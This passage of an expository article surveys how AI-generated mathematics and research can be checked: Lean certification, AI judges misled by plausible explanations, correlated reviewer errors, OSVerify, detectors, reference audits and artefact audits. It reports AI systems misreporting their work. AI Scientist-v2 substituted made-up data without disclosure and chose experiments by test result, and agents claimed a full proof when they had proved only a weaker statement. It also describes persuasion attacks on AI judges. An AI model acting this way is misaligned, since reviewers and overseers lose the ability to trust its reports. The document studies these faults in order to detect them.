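How the results were selected also matters. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. More than 3,600 of them therefore produced nothing that OpenAI released. Suppose the model wrote a convincing wrong proof for each of those, and OpenAI's screening caught 99% of them. About 36 wrong results would still get through, nearly a tenth of the number released. The real screening may have been better or worse, but when wrong proofs greatly outnumber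 right ones, errors make up a noticeable share of what passes even a very good check. Lean largely avoids this problem because it never accepts an invalid step for being well written.

The risk of error grows when results depend on one another. One of the most important papers in the release is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which is whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The paper is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

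Human mathematicians also build on recent work, but usually after others have had some time to read it. A model can write up a result in one paper, use it in two more, and have all three appear on the same day.

### What does a proof checker do?

Here is a complete theorem and proof in Lean:

```
theorem double_is_even (a : ℕ) : Even (a + a) :=
  ⟨a, rfl⟩
```

The first line is the claim that if *a* is a natural number, then *a* + *a* is even. The second line is the proof. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. The proof uses *a* as the value of *r*, and "rfl" marks the claim that the two sides are then identical. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking, puts *a* in place of *r* in the definition and compares *a* + *a* with *a* + *a*. They match, so it accepts the proof. If the second line had used *a* + 1,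 the kernel would have compared *a* + *a* with (*a* + 1) + (*a* + 1) and rejected the proof.

A long proof works the same way, with thousands of such steps. Each one must follow from definitions, results that Lean has already checked, or the standard axioms. A complete Lean version of the withdrawn paper would have exposed the sign error. Lean would have taken the sign from the definition every time, and it would have required a proof that the count was zero before accepting the theorem that depended on it.

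A few Lean features can weaken the check. The keyword "sorry" skips a step in a proof, so everything built on that step rests on something unproven. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also points to the command "native_decide", which hands part of the work to a compiler, so readers have to trust much more code than the kernel. A simple search can find both.

Formal proofs used to be too much work for most papers. Klowden and Tao estimated in March 2026 that translating a proof into Lean typically took five to ten times as long as writing the original proof. AI has quickly reduced that effort. OpenAI's model wrote Lean versions of its own results, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported in November that this ability to "autoformalize" proofs was changing the field.

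The method now works for some of the deepest questions in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. The October release proved, with a Lean version, that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. Before this, nobody had ruled out zeros in even a narrow strip of fixed width. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November 2026.

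### True theorems that miss the target

Lean would still accept the two lines above if the theorem were named "riemann_hypothesis". The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person has to decide whether that statement matches the paper's claim. According to noze, a mismatch causes no visible failure, only "a theorem that is true and off target".

The mistake can be very small. Fermat's last theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in natural numbers if *n* is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao point out that this assumes the natural numbers start at 1. In Lean they start at 0, so someone who translated the theorem word for word could get a certified proof that it is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Subtraction can also cause mistakes, because Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

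Something similar happened in late 2025 with Erdős Problem 124, which is less famous than Fermat's last theorem. The problem concerns finite sets of whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each number *d* in the set, add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for any such set, every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the numbers in the set, using each power of each number at most once.

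The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, which found a proof by itself. Lean accepted the proof, and people soon reported that AI had solved a problem open for decades. But the answer depends heavily on whether the powers include *d*⁰, which is 1. The Lean version allowed it, which makes the problem surprisingly easy.

To see why, let *x* be any number in the list of all the powers in increasing order. For each *d*, the powers of *d* smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Since the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, all the powers smaller than *x* add up to at least *x* − 1. Each number on the list is therefore at most 1 more than the total of the smaller ones, so the sums leave no gaps.

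Without the 1s, some numbers can't be made, such as 5 and 8 from powers of 3, 4 and 7, and it is much harder to show that these gaps eventually stop. Erdős and three colleagues conjectured this version in 1996, with the extra condition that the bases have no common factor, and Aristotle's proof did not settle it.

The confusion predated the AI system, because Erdős had later described the problem in a way that left it unclear whether 1 was allowed. The Lean version contained a separate slip, requiring the fractions to add up to exactly 1 instead of at least 1. Alexeev noticed this and had Aristotle prove the corrected version too. Everything Lean certified was true, but people who read only the headline thought Aristotle had proved something harder.

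A formal statement is harder to check when more of it is new. The statement of the 7/8 result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, which Leech and colleagues say leaves little room for rigging. A theorem about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet include needs new definitions, and any of them could be subtly wrong. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. The proofs among the 42% were valid, but some may have proved a statement that differs from the original problem.

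Someone checking the statement of a long formal proof can skip the thousands of lines of argument and read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. Testing the definitions on simple cases also helps. For example, trying *a* = 0 in the faulty version of Fermat's last theorem reveals the problem at once.

### Ten results that have held up

On 1 August 2026, two months before the large release, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs of the main result or results in each chapter. These results have had much more scrutiny. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reviews of individual chapters and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result. The reviews differ in depth, and three of the ten chapters had only one review. Sienicki and Sienicki organised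 the project and wrote some of the material, so they were not independent judges of it.

Readers of the October paper missed a real sign error, but reviewers can also report errors that do not exist. In an early report on the chapter about quantum parallel repetition, a topic in quantum information, a reviewer objected that the proof had confused success with failure. In the typeset paper, a bar over the symbol for an event meant that the event does not happen, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it, but it did not apply to the formula in the paper. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection.

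The strongest doubts are about the eighth chapter, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The conjecture puts an upper limit on the volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point of a regular grid inside it. Neither of the two reviewers found an error, but one asked for minor changes and the other for major ones, because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check.

This chapter also has a complete Lean proof, so the reviewer's complaint does not cast doubt on the result. The inequality is proved if the formal statement expresses it correctly. The paper's written argument could still have a gap, because Lean checks only the formal proof, and the written version may take a different route or skip a difficult step. A mathematician who wants to use the result can rely on the Lean proof, but one who wants to adapt the method needs the written argument to be right as well.

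Sienicki and Sienicki separate both of these from what the authors say they have achieved. Lean cannot check, for example, whether a result or method is new. Reviewers of the chapter on lower bounds for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, thought the mathematics was very likely correct. But they said that it relied on established techniques and that the paper should distinguish more clearly between a new result and a new method.

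Later work has provided a different kind of support. One of the August results was about the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a grid nearest to a given point. OpenAI's theorem is that in *n* dimensions, it is hard even to find a grid point within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the shortest distance. A later paper by Song raised the exponent from 1/400 to almost 1/8, which in a million dimensions raises the factor from about 1.04 to almost 5.6. Getting within a smaller factor is at least as hard, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, as long as both papers define the problem in the same way and make the same assumptions.

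Another result disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that groups of a certain kind can be recovered from an algebraic object built from them. OpenAI gave an infinite family of different groups that share the same object. Working separately at about the same time, Zhou found a pair of such groups. One pair is enough to refute the conjecture, so Zhou's pair would refute it even if OpenAI's proof had a flaw, but it does not confirm that the infinite family exists. Zhou also had help from an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two proofs are less independent than if people had found both without AI.

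## Are AI reviewers misled too, and does it help to ask several?

A coherent explanation makes most AI reviewers more likely to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Asking several of them has limited benefit because models often make the same mistakes. It has worked better to have one model look for errors and then check each suspected error separately.

### The same answer, with and without an explanation

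Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can interpret images as well as text. Each model acted as a judge, deciding whether a proposed answer to a question about a picture was right. One question was which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per person at the end of the period. Other pictures included medical scans and scenes that tend to make models report things that aren't there.

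A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered 180 such questions and got 96 wrong. Cai and colleagues kept the picture, the question and the answer fixed and changed only the explanation. For a "plain" explanation, GPT-5.4 mini justified its answer in 80 to 100 words without being told to be persuasive. The table shows how often the 14 judges rejected answers, on average.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
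|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Taken from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The persuasive explanations used 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts, but they misled the judges no more than plain explanations did. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and these ratings did not correlate with how much the technique misled the judges. A reviewer who watches for rhetoric would therefore miss most of the problem.

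Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it also accepted that answer 36–39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added.

The judges' ignorance can't be the whole cause. On a further set of easy questions, they gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when given no explanation, but only 77% when given a persuasive one.

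### Calculating discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones (discriminability) separately from the threshold at which it accepts an answer (decision criterion). Suppose we represent how correct each answer seems to the judge as a number. Right answers get higher numbers on average, but the numbers for right and wrong answers form overlapping bell curves. The judge accepts every answer above the threshold.

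Discriminability, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is negative if the judge leans towards accepting. We can calculate both from the two rejection rates:

*d*′ = *z*(wrong answers rejected) − *z*(right answers rejected)

*c* = ½ × [*z*(wrong answers rejected) + *z*(right answers rejected)]

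Here *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so *z*(0.5) is 0, and about 16% lies more than one standard deviation below it, so *z*(0.16) is about −1. The average rates give these results:

| | *z* for wrong answers | *z* for right answers | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | −0.533 | −1.146 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

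The judges became much more likely to accept answers but were about as bad as before at telling right answers from wrong ones. A *d*′ of 0.54 means that a judge would favor a randomly chosen right answer over a randomly chosen wrong one only about 65% of the time.

Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and then averaged them. The criterion fell by 0.39 and *d*′ rose by 0.04. The margin of error for the change in *d*′ ran from −0.16 to +0.26, so explanations may have somewhat helped or harmed the judges' discrimination, but they clearly made the judges more willing to accept claims.

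The effect barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3%, because the judges also accepted more right answers, offsetting most of the extra wrong ones. This offset depends on the mix of answers, which was close to half right and half wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a plain explanation for each would lead the average judge to accept 114 more wrong answers and only 11 more right ones.

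### Empty and mismatched explanations

In one of two controls, the judges read empty explanations, which consisted of general phrases about examining the image and weighing the relevant factors. These made the judges very slightly stricter, which suggests that the mere presence of an explanation was not enough to win acceptance.

The mismatched explanations were real reasoning about a different question on the same kind of image. All 14 judges became stricter, and the criterion rose by 0.95 on average. They rejected most of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones, so they were still no better at telling the two apart.

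People who rated a sample of the explanations gave the mismatched ones 4.1 out of 5 for readability but only 1.9 for how well they worked as reasoning for the answer. Explanations written to support the answer scored above 4 on both. Readable text that did not fit the answer therefore made the judges suspicious, which suggests that coherence influenced them more than fluency did. Coherence was a poor cue to correctness here, because GPT-5.4 mini could write a fitting explanation for a wrong answer as well as for a right one.

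Judges rejected even fewer wrong answers when an explanation came with apparent evidence. In a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, they rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 57.5% of those with a plain one. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, the rejection rate fell to 50.3%. The box showed where the object was but gave no evidence that it was the right answer. A real citation that doesn't support the sentence it follows could have the same effect on a reviewer.

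### The two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Gemini's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain explanations. Its criterion shifted by about the same small amount for empty explanations as for plausible ones, so it seems to have largely ignored their content. Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But plausible explanations swayed Luna on the photograph questions, so its resistance may not be general.

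Cai and colleagues ran every judge at the lowest reasoning setting its developer offered, and models that think for longer might do better. However, asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect. Adding an instruction to be conservative about accepting answers did not solve the problem either. Among the ten judges that received it, the instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, relative to explanations alone, but it helped one model a great deal and made another slightly worse.

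Questions about pictures are very different from peer review. They are easier in one respect, because the judge has the evidence, while someone reading the invented drug trial has no patients to examine. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that fabricated papers passed AI reviewers at rates of up to 82%, and that some reviewers noted concerns about a paper but still scored it high enough for acceptance.

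### Are AI reviews better than expert ones?

The best case for AI reviewers is King and Worthington (2026), *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 drafts that university researchers had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment in detail on papers before they go to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the experts' reviews as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same drafts, once with only the instructions the experts had received and once with specially written instructions and web search.

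GPT-5.5, from a different developer, compared the reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample of them. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews. King and Worthington had expected mixed results. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether GPT-5.5 merely preferred text that sounded like its own.

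Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews above human ones on five of seven criteria.

These measures test only indirectly whether a reviewer can detect unsound work. The lower rate of incorrect claims matters, because a reviewer who invents faults wastes authors' time and may cause a good paper to be rejected. But rapidPeer asks for constructive suggestions throughout the paper and discourages reviewers from looking for a fatal flaw. The comparison also used ordinary drafts, without a set of papers known to be unsound. A reviewer could score higher on helpfulness, breadth and accuracy while accepting that 24 patients recovered in a trial that never took place.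 King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

An experiment with planted errors, like the experiments at the *BMJ*, would come closer if it also included sound papers. The results would be useful to journals such as TMLR, whose AI reviews assess soundness.

Older models did badly at finding errors in research papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) reports that no model found more than 21.1% of the known errors, and that at most 6.1% of the errors a model reported matched a known one. Current models are much stronger. Later in 2025, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues already used a checker based on GPT-5 to look systematically for mistakes in published AI papers (*To Err Is Human*).

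### Judging research proposals

Models have done less well at deciding which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They kept only the preferences that experienced researchers held with strong confidence after discussing their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

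A model guessing at random on only 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The difference between Fable 5 and the newer models could therefore be mostly luck, and a score slightly below 50% would not show that a model's taste is worse than random. A commenter on the *TASTE* post also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, the August and November results do not show that models have become better at this as they have improved at mathematics.

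TASTE measures agreement with expert preferences about proposals, which have no results that could be unsound. Its low scores are compatible with King and Worthington's high ones because a model can write useful comments on a finished paper without being able to choose between two ideas.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

An editor who distrusts one AI reviewer might ask several and look for agreement. Agreement is strong evidence only if the reviewers' reports are independent.

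*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with multiple-choice questions. Its main measure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. If each question had four options and the models chose at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or basic design, and between models that were individually more accurate. Some of this agreement may occur simply because one wrong answer is often closer to the truth than the others and a good model may be more likely to choose it.

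This is a problem for a panel of AI reviewers, because the most accurate models, which an editor would naturally choose, also tend to make the most similar errors. King and Worthington sensibly chose a judge from a different developer, but that doesn't guarantee independence. Cai and colleagues' 14 judges came from five model families, and plausible explanations still moved the criterion towards acceptance for 12 of them. A majority vote among these judges would probably have moved the same way.

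Suppose a reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a serious error in a proof and never objects to a correct proof. One favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5. If twelve reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that they all miss the same one is 0.4¹², about 1 in 60,000, so twelve favourable reviews are very strong evidence that the proof is correct.

Now suppose that 30% of serious errors are of a kind that none of these reviewers ever notices, and that each reviewer independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but slightly more than 30% of serious errors get past all twelve. The likelihood ratio of twelve favourable reviews is then only about 3.3, so the last eleven reviews add very little to the first.

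### Twelve checks that missed an error

A recent proof in number theory shows how this can happen. The Manin constant is a ratio between two natural ways of measuring an elliptic curve, which is a kind of cubic equation. Yuri Manin conjectured that the constant is always 1 or −1 for a particular curve in each family of related ones. The conjecture remained open for over 50 years, until Chi, Liu and Nie proved it in *On the Manin Constant* (2026) with a great deal of help from AI.

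Their appendix records that AI agents at first reported solving the conjecture, but the authors found that the agents had proved only a weaker statement. After further prompting, the agents produced a full proof. Chi then ran 12 separate checks of a later version, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and all 12 reported no mistakes.

Liu checked the same output with OSVerify, a system for reviewing proofs, and it found one mistake. The draft falsely claimed that a certain power series always has ordinary fractions as coefficients, even for elliptic curves defined over the *p*-adic numbers, a larger number system that contains the fractions. The mistake affected three places, and OSVerify suggested a repair for all three. A second run with a stronger model found nothing else.

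The OSVerify run that found the mistake used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, which had missed it. So the way the system organised the work may have mattered more than the strength of the model. The twelve checks were separate runs, but they used only two models between them, so they were far from twelve independent opinions.

A similar case in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) makes it less likely that the first was luck, though Liu helped develop OSVerify. It involved a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

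### Finding errors and confirming them

OSVerify separates searching a whole proof for errors from judging whether a particular objection is right, two jobs that a reviewer normally does together. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that judging an objection is easier.

The first part, the proposer, tries to find every possible error. It looks at the whole proof, then splits it in two and usually splits each part again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces. For each piece, a model lists possible errors with the complete proof still available. Many of its objections will be trivial or mistaken.

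The second part, the validator, receives the problem, the proof and one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. In the main tests, it did this 16 times for each proposed error. OSVerify rejects the proof if any one error is judged serious at least a set number of times.

Nie and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on three sets of proofs that people had graded. Hard2Verify contains solutions to difficult competition problems, and First Proof consists of research problems. The team chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a situation in which the mathematics is too hard for the reviewer. The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of the right ones.

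| Test set | One judgement | 16 votes | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single judgement rejected too many correct proofs, so the only way to stay within the 5% limit was to accept everything. Voting helped considerably, but raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not improve results on the Putnam or First Proof sets.

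Voting has this limit because more votes only give a more precise estimate of how often a model rejects a proof. If the model rejects a certain wrong proof 20% of the time and a certain correct proof 30% of the time, a thousand votes will still rank the wrong proof above the correct one.

Rejecting a proof whenever any reviewer objects doesn't help either. If each of 16 reviewers has a 10% chance of raising a false objection to a correct proof, at least one will do so 81% of the time. In the tests on the Putnam and First Proof sets, this rule always exceeded the 5% limit. OSVerify can collect objections from many readings because it checks each objection before acting on it.

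This improves discriminability, unlike the explanations in the picture experiment. When 5% of correct proofs are rejected, *d*′ on the Putnam set works out to about 1.35 for 16 votes and 2.18 for OSVerify. OSVerify also did better than voting when both used the same amount of computing power, so its advantage doesn't come only from using more.

The benefit for human experts depends on what share of the proofs are correct. If one in ten is correct and experts read every proof that passes, the rates in the First Proof row imply that they would read about seven proofs for each correct one after 16 votes, and about five after OSVerify.

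Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same proofs they reported results on, which usually makes a method look somewhat better than it is. In a fairer test, they set the threshold for the Putnam problems using a separate set of correct proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and 2 of 50 correct ones, while voting rejected no proofs. The test sets are also small. With 50 correct proofs, a 5% limit on false rejections allows only two.

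All of these errors were in the text. OSVerify can check whether a theorem's conditions hold because the problem and the proof contain the information needed. The same procedure could find a faulty inference in a medical paper, but if it were used to vote 16 times on whether the patients existed, each vote would still be a guess.

### Mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models to review eleven OpenAI preprints, apparently from the release of 722 manuscripts. Each preprint claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one, which human experts confirmed and OpenAI's internal models had missed. After revisions, the main conclusions of all eleven papers still held.

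The developers reported this result themselves, and they do not say how many false objections OSVerify raised to these papers. The eleven papers were not a random sample, so we can't conclude that every manuscript in the release contains a mistake. But the result is good evidence that a paper can pass a developer's checks and still contain errors that a differently organised AI review can find.

It also shows why reviewers have to judge how serious a mistake is. An author can often replace a false intermediate claim with a weaker true one that is enough for the theorem, as Chi and colleagues did in the Manin proof. An editor who rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have turned down all eleven, even though their main results were right.

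## Which checks expose an empirical claim that nothing supports?

A check can expose an invented result only if its outcome can depend on whether anyone did the work. Recalculating the percentages in the invented drug trial won't help, because 24 is 40% of 60 whether or not any patients existed. Asking the hospital for records of the trial could expose the invention, because a hospital that never ran the trial won't have any.

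If a claim is equally likely to pass a check whether or not evidence supports it, the check has a likelihood ratio of 1, and repeating it doesn't help. Rereading the manuscript is mostly a check of this kind. It can catch carelessly invented data, such as averages that fail the GRIM test, but not data invented with care.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Running an AI-text detector is one of the easiest checks, but it doesn't expose unsupported claims. A detector estimates whether a language model wrote the text, so there is no reason to expect it to distinguish an AI-written report of a real trial from an AI-written report of an imaginary one.

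The best detectors are now good at identifying AI-written text. Jessica Hullman's *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* reviews several audits of one detector, Pangram. The research group Epoch AI tested it on 495 passages written by people, and it wrongly flagged none. It caught all 297 AI passages that came from simple prompts, but missed 30 of 297 when the model had to imitate a particular author. Pangram's own audit of 15,420 documents by students writing in English as a second language also found no false alarms. A 2023 study reported that detectors were biased against such writers, but it used only 91 essays and did not test Pangram.

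Correctly flagging a paper as AI-written can still mislead an editor, because a researcher may run a trial properly and then have a model write it up in better English. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers are unsound, and models wrote the text of 60% of the unsound papers and 40% of the sound ones. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag 440 papers, 320 of them sound, and pass 80 unsound papers written by people.

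An AI detector's results also depend on its settings. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that when NeurIPS changed the length of text that Pangram examined at a time, the share of papers with an AI score of at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

Even *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, the pledge to turn down review requests for such papers, does not recommend accepting or rejecting papers on this evidence alone. But Hullman, who helps maintain the pledge, suggests in a blog post that conferences reject papers that Pangram flags as mostly AI-written. This would save reviewers time, but in the example, conferences would reject 320 sound papers.

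### Do the references exist?

Checking whether references exist also takes little effort. A program looks up each cited title in databases, and a person searches for any the program can't find. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody read the cited source, because it doesn't exist.

Several audits have found such references in published papers:

- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, about 1% of the 4,841 papers scanned. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. The counts come from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, although its staff checked each case by hand.
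- *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. About 300 of them, or 1.7%, contained invented references.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examines research on computing education. Its authors started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

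Medicine shows a similar rise. According to 机器之心, a Columbia University study in *The Lancet* found at least one invented reference in about 4 of every 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 and about 57 of every 10,000 in early 2026.

These shares are still small, so a reference list with no invented entries is very weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose 5% of unsound papers and 0.5% of sound ones contain an invented reference. Finding one multiplies the odds that the paper is unsound by 10, while finding none multiplies the odds that it is sound by only about 1.05.

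Checking references against a database may work better as a deterrent. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who heads arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for papers containing conclusive evidence, such as invented references, that the authors had not checked a model's output. All the authors lose the right to submit for a year, and after that arXiv will post their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. But authors can avoid the penalty by running the same database search before they submit.

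A reference can also be real but not support the sentence that cites it. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabricated citations from "contextually unsupported" ones. The invented drug trial might cite a real study of the enzyme in mice as evidence that blocking it helps patients. A database search would find the study but not reveal the mismatch. Checking a source's content, which *From existence checking to semantic auditing* calls semantic auditing, takes longer because someone has to read the source.

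*Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* suggests keeping source checks manageable by having authors submit a short note explaining how their sources support a few of their paper's most important factual claims. Reviewers would check only those claims. This seems sensible, particularly for broad claims followed by a long list of references, where a reviewer doesn't know which source to open. But a language model could write the note too, so reviewers would still need to read the sources.

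Even a perfect reference list supports only what a paper says about earlier research. The fake papers in *TAB-AUDIT* had real references and invented results.

### Code, data and logs

A reviewer needs a paper's artefacts to check its own results. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) measured how much these artefacts help. They gave two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, a problem they had made up, so that neither system could rely on remembered answers. Each example was a row of coloured shapes that either satisfied or broke a hidden rule, such as one requiring exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to find a method for predicting whether a row satisfied the rule, test it and write a paper.

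Luo and colleagues looked for four faults that can go unnoticed in a finished paper. The first was choosing easy tests. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that AI Scientist-v2 made 18% of its choices from the easiest group when it could not see the best existing scores, and 47% when it could.

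Another fault is data leakage, which occurs when a system learns from data it should use only for the final test. To detect it, the researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so that a system could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively, without leakage. They found no clear leakage, but in three of 20 runs AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy. It had sometimes replaced the data with a smaller or made-up set, and its papers did not always disclose this, so a reader could mistake the score for an excellent result on the right data.

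The researchers also checked whether the systems reported only the more flattering of two equally good measures. They found no sign of this, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions mentioned first.

The last fault was choosing which experiment to report by its test result, which rewards luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five experiments to choose from, then swapped the test results so that the experiment with the worst earlier results had the best test result. AI Scientist-v2 never chose that experiment before the swap but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.

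The researchers then tested whether an AI auditor could find these faults, along with undisclosed changes to the data. Half of the examples had a fault, which had either occurred naturally or been planted by the researchers. When the auditor saw only the paper, it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the code and logs raised its accuracy to 81.5%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, rose from 0.42 to 0.81.

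Suppose a journal uses this auditor on 1,000 papers, 200 of them unsound, and the auditor has the same error rate on sound and unsound papers.

| | Paper only | Paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound papers flagged | 107 | 163 |
| Unsound papers passed | 93 | 37 |
| Sound papers flagged | 370 | 148 |
| Sound papers passed | 430 | 652 |
| Unsound share of papers passed | 18% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 52% |

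Auditing only the papers would be almost useless. It would reduce the unsound share from 20% to 18% and raise 370 false alarms. Auditing the artefacts as well would reduce the unsound share to 5%, but almost half of the flags would still be wrong, so someone should investigate a flagged paper before rejecting it.

The actual error rates were unequal. In the earlier version of the study, the auditor with artefacts caught 78% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. At those rates, about 7% of the papers passed would be unsound and 39% of the flags would be correct. The auditor had instructions describing each fault, so it might do worse on faults nobody anticipated, though newer models might do better.

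Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require complete logs and code for AI-generated research. Storing them costs money, and some developers may not want to reveal how their systems work. A dishonest author could also edit logs to hide a fault. For the earlier study, the researchers planted data leakage in a project by changing its code, and edited its logs to match.

### Asking the authors

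An editor can also ask authors about their work. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR who co-wrote the artefact study, tried this between 14 and 28 August 2026. According to 机器之心, he informally picked ten submissions already headed for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one did not turn up, which left seven meetings.

Shah asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, and more detailed ones about formulas and the design of experiments. Three sole authors could not answer the basic questions. Two of them seemed to have almost no understanding of their papers, and the third could not find where the paper supported key results from its abstract. For three other papers, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details.

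Only one paper's author answered everything, and Shah found a major error in one of that paper's main claims. The author acknowledged the error and may resubmit a corrected version. TMLR rejected all ten papers.

The sample was small and informal, and it contained only papers that an editor already considered bad. We therefore can't use it to estimate how many TMLR authors don't understand their papers. Shah also held no meetings about papers he expected to accept, so we don't know how often a good researcher would struggle with the same questions.

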